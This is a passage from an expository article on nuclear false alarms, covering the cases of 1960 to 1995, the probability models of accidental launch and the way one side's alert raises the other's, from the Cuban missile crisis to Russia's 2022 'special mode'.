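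Petrov later gave several reasons for reporting a false alarm. He did not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had come into service before it was ready. Soviet ground radars also showed nothing, but they could not have detected missiles from America so soon after launch. The lack of a radar detection became good evidence only some minutes later, after he had made his report.

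General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed the alarm in the 1990s, so its occurrence does not depend on Petrov's word. The account of Petrov's thinking, however, rests on interviews he gave years later, after the decision had made him famous. He had no authority to launch anything, and his job was to assess the warning for his superiors. No public evidence shows what they would have done if he had called it genuine, or that Soviet nuclear forces raised their alert that night. The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence, although if he had reported a real attack, his superiors would have had very little time to discover the mistake.

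### A research rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its early flight looked to Russian radar operators like that of an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

This warning went higher up the chain of command than any of the American ones, reaching President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was flying away from their territory, and it came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. It is not publicly known whether Yeltsin seriously considered retaliating. His own remarks are the main evidence for the reaction in Moscow, much as Petrov's are for the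 1983 incident.

American officers had faced a similar problem on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, to train its crews. Early in a flight, tracking data fit a range of possible impact points. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that for one of these missiles the range included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A real launch is harder to dismiss than a computer fault because further checks with working sensors will confirm that something is flying. To rule out an attack, officers have to know about the launch beforehand or wait until the missile's path becomes clear.

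### What exposed the errors

People usually give four reasons why officers recognised these warnings as false: another sensor contradicted them, the reported attack was an implausible size, the political situation was calm, and an operator had doubts. No single reason accounts for all five of the best-known cases.

| Alarm | Other sensors | Attack reported | Political situation |
|---|---|---|---|
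| October 1960 | No warning satellites yet | Dozens of missiles | Khrushchev in New York |
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | About 1,400 missiles | Strained, but no direct crisis |
| June 1980 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Two missiles, then 200, then over 2,000 | Worse, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| September 1983 | Radars could not yet have seen a missile | Five missiles | Very tense, weeks after Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner |
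| January 1995 | Unclear | One missile | Calm |

The American cases of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence for checking one sensor against another. The faults affected only the processed data, so officers could compare it with the correct readings from satellites and radars. This check did not help in 1960 and came too late for Petrov's first decision.

The size of an apparent attack is a less reliable guide to whether a warning is real. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, but the test data of November 1979 simulated the kind of all-out attack that American officers expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that the simulated attack could not be mistaken for a local glitch, because it appeared at all the main command posts. A rule of dismissing small attacks would also fail if an enemy began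 with a few missiles aimed at leaders or command posts.

The same article attributes some of the early scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. Tension was much higher in June 1980 and September 1983, but officers still rejected the warnings.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. In their view the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machines' failures. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, since aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack and many more steps are needed before a nuclear mission can begin. Peter Huessy, a defence analyst who supports keeping ICBMs, relies on their report in an article for Warrior Maven. He calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and stresses that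 nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference.

The American records largely support this view. In 1979 and 1980, no false warning led officers to bring the president into a conference or begin preparing for a launch. Even the alarm of November 1979 lasted only minutes. The best-known contrary evidence comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, later CIA director and defense secretary. According to Gates, William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Gates writes that Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

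Gates dated these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places them on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because SAC's false display began at 2:26 that morning and showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, whereas the November display showed about 1,400. Gates may have confused the two alarms, since he also blamed an exercise tape. If June is right, Brzezinski was preparing to advise retaliation based on numbers that the command posts had already recognised as false. The duty officers' checks would have worked, but their conclusion would have been slow to reach him.

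GAO was less reassured than the senators. It wrote in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and its witness told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

 

GAO also linked those incidents to lax test procedures, which suggests that poor management contributed as well as a faulty chip. On 7 June 1980 Brown privately told Carter that he considered the situation very serious and that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. Six days later, in suggested answers for the press, he wrote that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. The two statements are compatible if human judgement makes up for the computers' failures, but preventing such an action then depends entirely on people.

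Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that people can always catch false alarms. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been worse. The sensors would have shown real missiles during a test, and officers expecting an attack might have launched the bombers. Sagan also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. NORAD's habit of testing software on its live computers, after it failed to get money for a separate one, supports this view.

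His argument about timing is harder to test. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, and they did not lead to war, which counts against the idea that only calm prevented disaster. But a few alarms cannot show how officers would behave in every crisis, and launching on warning was much less practical in 1962 than it later became.

After the June alarms, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission, because he did not think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should review the problems alone. He also wanted the country to be able to ride out a large attack, so that a president would not have to respond in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide. That ability would have reduced the danger from any false warnings that better computers failed to prevent.

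Repeated false alarms also make officers more likely to dismiss a real warning. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, complained in 1979 of "complacency" about false alarms. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let them lead anyone to ignore a real alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data, but their investigation did not answer the question.

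## How likely a launch on a false warning is

How far officers should trust a warning depends on how often attacks happen as well as on how good the sensors are. As an invented example, suppose a rival attacks once in a thousand years on average, and the warning system detects every attack but also gives a serious false warning once every ten years. In a thousand years, officers would receive one true warning and about a hundred false ones, so each warning would have about a 1 percent chance of being real.

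Ninety-nine percent of this system's warnings are false, even though it never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in about 3,650. This is because days without an attack far outnumber days with one.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. For rare events it takes this form:

chance that a warning is real = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + f)

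Here *a* is the number of attacks a year, *d* is the share of attacks the system detects, and *f* is the number of serious false warnings a year. With the numbers above, the chance is 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1 percent. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American warning system, treats such a probability as a degree of belief.

If a crisis raises the rate of attacks to 0.1 a year, the same warning from the same sensor is 50 percent likely to be real, because attacks are then as frequent as false warnings. An attack is still improbable, since a month-long crisis would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing one.

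Officers are therefore right to take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but nobody knows the rate of attacks. If the true rate in the crisis were 0.01 a year, the warning would have a 9 percent chance of being real. Officers who assumed a rate of 0.1 would put the chance at 50 percent, and they would see nothing on their screens to show that they were wrong.

### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology can greatly improve these odds. Suppose the second sensor confirms every real attack but only one false warning in a hundred. False warnings that occur once in ten years would then be confirmed once in a thousand years.

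Checking one sensor against another works only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If one false warning in ten came from a shared fault, such as an error in the computers that combine their data, the second sensor would catch 99 percent of the other false warnings but none of those caused by the shared fault.

| | False warnings a year | Chance a warning is real, calm | Chance a warning is real, crisis |
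|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1 | 1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.001 | 50% | 99% |
| Two sensors, with a tenth of false warnings from a shared fault | 0.011 | 8% | 90% |

*Arithmetic from the invented rates in the text.*

With the shared fault, the second sensor reduces false warnings ninefold instead of a hundredfold. A better radar would hardly help, because even if it rejected every other false warning, the shared fault would still cause 0.01 a year.

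### Setting the threshold

Every warning system has a detection threshold, the strength of evidence it needs before it reports an attack. A system with a lower threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a thesis by an American naval officer, concluded that reducing either error increases the other, which is true for any given set of sensors.

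*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies the same trade-off in an imaginary alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. The threshold is the number of votes needed. The mathematics would also fit a group of independent sensors. In the example below, each of four members has an 80 percent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10 percent chance when there has been no attack.

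| Votes needed | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 34% |
| 2 | 97% | 5% |
| 3 | 82% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.01% |

*Arithmetic from Aambø's formula for equal votes, with invented probabilities.*

Plotting the second column against the third gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the standard way to show how a detector trades one error for the other. Aambø chose the point on the curve where the detection probability exceeded the false-alarm probability by the most. In this example that point is two votes, but in Aambø's simulations of a four-member alliance it was usually a majority.

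That measure is a poor guide when attacks are rare, because it gives the two percentages equal weight however often each situation arises. If there were a hundred false scares for every real attack, the two-vote rule would produce about five mistaken retaliations per real attack. Requiring three votes would reduce this to about 0.4. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies a warning model to Pearl Harbor, points out that the consequences of the errors matter too. A false alert that sends bomber crews to their aircraft wastes fuel and adds some danger, but one that launches missiles starts a nuclear war. A government can sensibly use a low threshold for alerting bomber crews and a very high one for launching missiles.

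Critics worry less than supporters of high readiness that a high threshold would weaken deterrence, and Aambø's model partly supports them. In it, an attacker gains B if nobody retaliates and loses C if somebody does, so it attacks only when the probability of retaliation is below B ÷ (B + C). If C is 99 times B, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker, and even the unanimous rule gives a 41 percent chance. But the model assumes that the attacker knows the odds and weighs them calmly. Supporters of launch on warning fear an attacker that expects to destroy most of the missiles on the ground, and so expects a much smaller C.

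### From one warning to a yearly risk

The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the number of serious false warnings a year multiplied by the chance that each one leads to a launch. If there is an average of one serious false warning every ten years, and each has a 1 percent chance of leading to a launch, the risk is 0.1 percent a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. If each warning had a 10 percent chance of leading to a launch, the 30-year risk would be about 26 percent.

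An average chance of launch can hide how much of the risk is concentrated in crises. For example, if leaders would launch on one serious false warning in a thousand in calm times but on one in five during a crisis, and a month-long crisis occurred every eight years, crises would take up about 1 percent of the time but account for two-thirds of the risk. A long record of false warnings handled safely in calm years would be little evidence of how safely leaders would handle them in a crisis.

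### Marsh's waiting times

Marsh applied this reasoning to NORAD figures. She counted six threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983 and treated them as about one false alarm a year. She calculated that if a president were willing to launch on one kind of sensor alone, the average wait for an accidental nuclear war could be as short as a year. She presented the one-year figure as a lower bound, since a false alarm would have to last long enough to convince the president.

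If the president waited for warnings from two kinds of sensor, a mistaken launch would require two overlapping false alarms. Marsh allowed 30 minutes for an ICBM's flight and three minutes to launch in response, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an average wait of 19,467 years for such an overlap. She used "launch on warning" only for the policy of launching on a warning from one kind of sensor, although under either policy the missiles would launch before any attacking warhead had exploded.

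The gap between one year and 19,467 years is a strong argument for a second sensor, but the larger figure holds only if the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, the average wait would fall to about 100 years. Marsh's count includes the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. These happened while the sensors were working properly, so they do not show how often sensors fail, or how often two would fail together.

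### A false alarm during a crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) combined a model of the sequence from warning to launch with NORAD's data on false alarms. They argued that in a serious crisis both superpowers would feel forced to adopt launch on warning, because otherwise they would have almost no time to decide. They found that under that posture, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

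The danger in such a model is that officers will not resolve an alarm before the deadline for launching. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) later used this approach and took many of its times from Wallace and colleagues. If officers need *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and have *w* minutes before the deadline, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). The central value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. An American president would have about 20 minutes to respond to an apparent ICBM attack, and only 0.3 percent of alarms would last that long. In an apparent submarine attack, the president would have just over three minutes, and about 40 percent of alarms would last that long.

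The number of unresolved alarms in a crisis depends heavily on the kind of attack the alarms appear to show. At NORAD's 1983 rate of about 21 conferences a month on possible threats, a month-long crisis would produce about eight unresolved alarms if every alarm looked like a submarine attack, but only 0.06 if every one looked like an ICBM attack.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, when many concerned real missile tests. She also objected that they assumed retaliation was automatic once an alarm had lasted too long. Her first objection applies to the 1986 paper too, to the extent that it relies on the same counts. The paper's 50 percent figure is the chance of a sufficiently severe alarm during a crisis. The chance of war is lower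 if leaders sometimes decide not to launch, and the paper did not estimate how often crises occur.

### An estimate for every year

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia might launch by mistake. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an outcome and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. They added the rates of events when any one of them would be enough, and multiplied the rate of the first event by the probabilities of the others when several conditions had to hold together. The model treated false warnings as a Poisson process, in which warnings arrive independently at a constant average rate. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input from a range.

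| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One Cuban missile crisis in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false warning in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case, in 1995, without a launch |
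| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

*Selected inputs from Barrett and colleagues; the 33 and 50 percent averages are arithmetic from their distributions.*

Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of a mistaken launch at 2 percent a year on average, with a median of 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of their results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent a year. If those rates stayed constant for 30 years, the low end would mean less than a 1 percent chance of a mistaken launch and the high end almost 90 percent. When they assumed that no leader would launch in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent a year and the median to 0.3 percent. A terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistook for an attack by the other contributed far less to the risk than ordinary false alarms.

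The weakest inputs to Barrett and colleagues' estimate are the probabilities that a leader would launch in response to a false warning. They began by treating every probability between zero and one as equally likely, then adjusted for the evidence. For calm times, the only evidence was the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which President Yeltsin did not launch. That one case lowers the average probability only to one third, which seems implausibly high, even for a leader who received a convincing warning. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the part of their estimate that covers calm times would shrink by a factor of about 33.

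Under this method, halving the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. Fewer past alarms also mean fewer cases of officers stopping one before it reached a leader, so the formula assigns a higher chance that they will fail to stop the next one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that some of their inputs were probably too high, but also that they had left out many ways a launch could happen. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single number.

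### What the models cannot establish

Nobody has ever launched on a false warning, so there is no observed launch rate to check these estimates against. Barrett and colleagues tested theirs against the 37 years without a nuclear war from 1975 to 2012. That record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly probability above about 8 percent, but it does little to distinguish between lower probabilities. The chance of getting through those years without a mistaken launch would have been 47 percent at a yearly probability of 2 percent, and 99 percent at 0.02 percent.

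Agreement between models doesn't make the estimates much more reliable either. The engineer Martin Hellman had estimated the risk of nuclear deterrence failing at about 1 percent a year, close to the median estimate of Barrett and colleagues. But his figure covered every route to a US-Russian nuclear war, while theirs covered only mistaken launches. They also used his estimate of how often crises occur.

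The false-alarm data are old and cover only American systems. NORAD has not released comparable rates since the mid-1980s, and Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian systems behaved much like American ones. Later models still depend on uncertain inputs. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* says that its model "cannot assess the accuracy of the input". Aambø does not estimate a yearly risk, and assumes that alliance members judge independently while admitting that this is highly unlikely.

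Independence is doubtful in the nuclear case because a crisis can change how officers read their sensors. Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the political situation. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence, so a crisis and one false alarm could produce high confidence in an attack that wasn't happening. With the invented numbers used earlier, positive indications from two of the three would mean only a 50 percent chance that the attack was real, and all three would raise it to 99 percent. Blair also reported that during a nuclear crisis NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

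Astronomers face a version of the same problem with much better data. *SNEWS* describes a network that compares alarms from several detectors to give early notice of exploding stars. The network's designers assumed that each detector might give a false alarm every week, and they aimed for no more than one false alert a century from the whole network. Because individual alarms are so frequent, they can check for faults that affect several detectors together. A nuclear warning system with a handful of serious false alarms in a decade provides almost no data for such a check.

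The models also leave out the prevention of deliberate attacks, which supporters of high readiness consider its main benefit. If launch on warning adds 0.001 to the annual probability of a mistaken war but prevents deliberate attacks that would otherwise occur more often than once in a thousand years, it makes nuclear war less likely overall. Barrett and colleagues did not estimate the likelihood of deliberate attacks, and they assumed that a crisis was equally likely whatever posture the two countries adopted, so their results are not enough to decide whether to keep the option of launching on warning.

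The modellers' best reply is that a model can compare safety measures even when it cannot reliably estimate the total risk. If Barrett and colleagues overestimated the chance of launch tenfold, halving the number of unresolved alarms would still halve the risk from those alarms. Hellman adds in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that working through sequences of events can reveal routes to nuclear use that analysts would otherwise miss, though he thinks the method needs much more research before anyone can apply it fully to deterrence.

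In Barrett and colleagues' model, the time leaders have to decide was among the inputs that most affected the risk. When they assumed that both countries had moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, or to 0.5 percent if only one country did so. Lowering alert levels part of the time also reduced the risk, roughly in proportion to the time spent off alert. These comparisons are more credible than the totals, but they depend on the same assumptions. Barrett and colleagues warned that a country could exploit its rival's trust by bringing submarines back for a surprise attack. They also assumed that officers with more time would resolve more alarms, which would not be true of a fault that nobody could identify before the deadline.

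## How one side's higher alert raises the other's

A government that raises its alert level to protect its forces does many of the things it would do before attacking. Crews load bombers, submarines leave port and trucks bring warheads out of storage. A rival can see the activity but not the reason for it, so it may raise its own alert as a precaution, which seems to confirm the fear behind the original alert. Higher alerts also make accidents more likely when the other side is most inclined to mistake an accident for an attack.

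### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In a chapter first published in 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained the problem by imagining a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked out how much fear it would take to make shooting first worthwhile. In Ellsberg (1960), *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a country compares the outcomes of striking and waiting. Suppose that, relative to peace, striking first costs it L1 and being struck first costs it L2. If it strikes, it loses L1. If it waits, its expected loss is L2 multiplied by *p*, the chance that its rival will attack. Striking is therefore the better choice when

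*p* > L1 ÷ L2

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. If striking first means a loss of 60 and being struck first means a loss of 80, the threshold is 75 percent, so a government that thinks an attack is 50 percent likely should still wait. If the two losses are equal, the government has no reason to strike first even when it is certain of an attack.

An alert can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which forces it readies. In the example below, countries A and B each start with costs of 60 and 80, and A then raises its alert.

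| What A does | A's threshold | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |
| Sends submarines to sea, where B cannot find them | 60 ÷ 64 = 94% | 76 ÷ 80 = 95% |
| Moves unprotected missiles within range of B's forces | 40 ÷ 80 = 50% | 60 ÷ 120 = 50% |

*Arithmetic from Ellsberg's formula, with invented costs.*

The submarines calm the crisis because B would suffer heavier retaliation if it struck first, and A would lose less if B did. The unprotected missiles make the crisis worse because they could destroy many of B's weapons in a first strike but would not survive one, so both countries now have more to gain by striking first. Ellsberg made this argument against a plan to put slow-reacting American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would have destroyed them, so they would have done little to deter an attack while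 making an American first strike more effective.

Schelling asked whether fear could also feed on itself. He found that it would not if both leaders calculated carefully and knew the basic chance that the other would attack without good reason. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side waits if that chance is below 50 percent. If it is 20 percent on both sides, neither attacks and worrying about the other's worries changes nothing, but if it is 80 percent on one side, both attack.

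Fear can build up if the two sides have imperfect warning systems. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will act on weaker evidence of one, even though this makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. That risk gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Both sides are responding sensibly to the danger they see, but their responses increase it. Depending on the numbers, the danger either levels off or ends in war. In Schelling's model, an alarm leads straight to an attack, which is too pessimistic given how often officers have caught false warnings. But the model fits Blair's report that NORAD counted political tension as evidence of an attack.

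Schelling also concluded that a country can gain by making its rival harder to surprise. He compared this to a business partner buying a second padlock for the shared vault because the other partner cannot afford one. Neither partner can then rob the vault alone, so neither has to worry that the other will.

### What an alert does inside a force

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken compared a country's central command to a safety catch that stops many separate commanders from firing. An alert begins to release the catch, because forces that might lose contact with the capital need to be able to act on their own. Blair described the same change in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) as a shift from negative control, which prevents unauthorised launches, to positive control, which ensures that authorised launches go ahead.

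The Soviet command system had an explicit step of this kind. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that in peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for transmitting the order. Leaders might have sent this command fairly readily if they suspected an attack, because it did not commit them to a launch, but it removed a major barrier to launching.

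Scott Sagan argued that accidents under these conditions are hard to prevent. *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) examined the dangers of American alerts, and his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a failure, and that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding interactions. High reliability theory holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if it puts safety first, trains constantly and has backups. Sagan had expected the good safety record to support high reliability theory, but he found so many near misses that he thought normal accident theory explained more.

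A Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s gives some support to both theories. According to Podvig, the command centres of the missile forces received an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one of the about thirty centres recognised the mistake and ignored the order. Their judgement was a strong safeguard, but in a crisis more officers would probably have obeyed, because they would have been expecting such an order.

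### Bombers in the air

In the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in flight at all times so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground. Ellsberg listed this airborne alert among the measures that should calm a crisis, since it protected the bombers without making an American first strike much stronger. But the planes carried hydrogen bombs for years, and some of them crashed.

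On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it over the Spanish village of Palomares. Three of its four hydrogen bombs fell on land, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. The US Navy took about 80 days to recover the fourth from the sea. On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard another B-52, which crashed onto the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its four bombs also went off and contaminated the ice, but neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

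Sagan thought the bomber crash at Thule could have contributed to a false alarm of a Soviet attack. The bomber had been sent to watch the American warning radar there. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken line. If the plane had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

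The Air Force stopped routinely flying with nuclear weapons after Thule. Official sources cited by the National Security Archive count 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between about 1950 and 1980, and none since. Smaller incidents were far more common. In a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, Blair (2014) mentions a document listing at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents from 1950 to 1968.

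The Soviet record suggests that the number of accidents depended heavily on how the armed forces kept their weapons. Podvig found no indication that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board, and he knows of no Soviet equivalent of Palomares. The navy did keep nuclear-armed submarines at sea, and it lost three of them, along with 25 nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks the most serious accidents are now known, although almost no documents are available.

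### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, after American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy blockaded the island and the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step from general war. Burr and Kimball (2022) write in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that Soviet forces also raised their alert, though not as far. Neither side has raised its alert that high since.

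Several of the dangerous incidents that followed happened because forces were on alert:

- An Atlas ICBM at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch when the alert began, according to an extract from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Crews put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile anyway on 26 October. If Soviet intelligence had known about the warheads, it might have mistaken the test for an attack.
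- On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at a Wisconsin airfield ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was probably a bear.
- On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American F-102A fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles because of the alert. A list of mishaps by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American peace group, notes that the pilots could use them at their own discretion.

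The alert did not cause every false alarm during the crisis. On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. They told NORAD that a missile was about to hit Florida, and the mistake became clear when nothing exploded. This could have happened in any week, but a missile launch from Cuba was easy to believe during the crisis.

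In the best-known incident, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, repeated in Arms Control Wonk, three officers had to agree to fire it, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The story rests largely on one crew member's recollections, and others have disputed how close the captain came to firing. But the crew could have fired without permission. Podvig writes that Soviet crews took custody of naval nuclear weapons once they were aboard, and that Soviet weapons in those years had no locks that required a code.

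### The American alert of October 1973

In the closing days of the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Washington that he might send troops on his own to enforce a ceasefire. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and other officials responded early on 25 October by moving American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. Crews on Guam loaded B-52s with nuclear weapons, according to Air & Space Magazine's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear “Incoming!”*

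Burr and Kimball consider Brezhnev's message a bluff and the alert an overreaction. They say Nixon took no part in the decision because he was drunk. CIA papers declassified decades later point to another possible motive. The news agency JTA reports that American intelligence had signs that a Soviet ship was taking nuclear weapons to Egypt. If officials believed this, the alert was easier to justify, whether or not the ship was carrying any.

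The Soviet leadership was disconcerted but did not raise its own alert, and the crisis soon passed. While U.S. forces were on alert, mechanics repairing a siren at an air base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines before the duty officer called them back, and nobody in Moscow could have known that the alarm was an accident.

### Able Archer 83

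In November 1983, six weeks after the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov reported, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack, and an exercise would have been good cover for one. During the exercise, the Soviet air force put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual activity but advised his commander not to raise the American alert. The exercise ended on schedule, and the Soviet aircraft stood down.

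Historians disagree over how alarmed the leaders in Moscow were. In 1990 a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders might really have feared an attack, and that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. The board thought it fortunate that Perroots had held back, since he did not know how frightened the Soviet leaders might be. Simon Miles, a historian who has worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that Soviet officers watched the exercise closely but did not expect an attack.

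The aircraft alert is better documented than any fear in the Kremlin, and commanders could have ordered it as a precaution without believing that war was near. Some of the evidence may be gone. In October 2021, the National Security Archive sued the CIA for key war-scare papers that another intelligence agency had lost. Whether or not Soviet leaders feared an attack, one side's exercise led the other to ready nuclear weapons. Perroots prevented the next step, an American alert in response to the Soviet one.

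### Russia's "special mode" of 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin ordered his deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty". Outsiders did not recognise this as a readiness level. It might have meant that he had sent the preliminary command, but the defence ministry described only extra staff on duty at headquarters. American officials said they saw no significant change in Russia's nuclear forces, and they did not change their own alert level.

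The United States also postponed and later cancelled a routine Minuteman III missile test to avoid any misunderstanding. In 1962 the base at Vandenberg had gone ahead with its test during a much more dangerous crisis. In April 2022, Burr and Kimball still worried that if Putin had really raised the alert, an accident or miscalculation could cause an escalation nobody wanted.

### Forces without nuclear weapons

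Bracken compared nuclear alerts to the mobilisations of 1914, when Europe's armies had to call up millions of reservists and move them by train before they could fight. Russia's army was slow to assemble, so its government had reason to begin early and ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it mobilised and declared war. The plan required German troops to enter neutral Luxembourg and Belgium almost at once, which left hardly any gap between mobilising and attacking.

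In Ellsberg's terms, Russia's precaution made waiting more dangerous for Germany. The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the idea that the mobilisations dragged unwilling governments into war. He argues that the leaders understood what general mobilisation meant and chose to accept the risk. If he is right, they still made the decisions themselves, though under pressure from military timetables.

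Even a missile landing on a rival's territory does not always start this process. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake publicly and later dismissed three air force officers for breaking procedures. Pakistan's air defences had tracked the missile, but its government responded with protests and a demand for a joint investigation.

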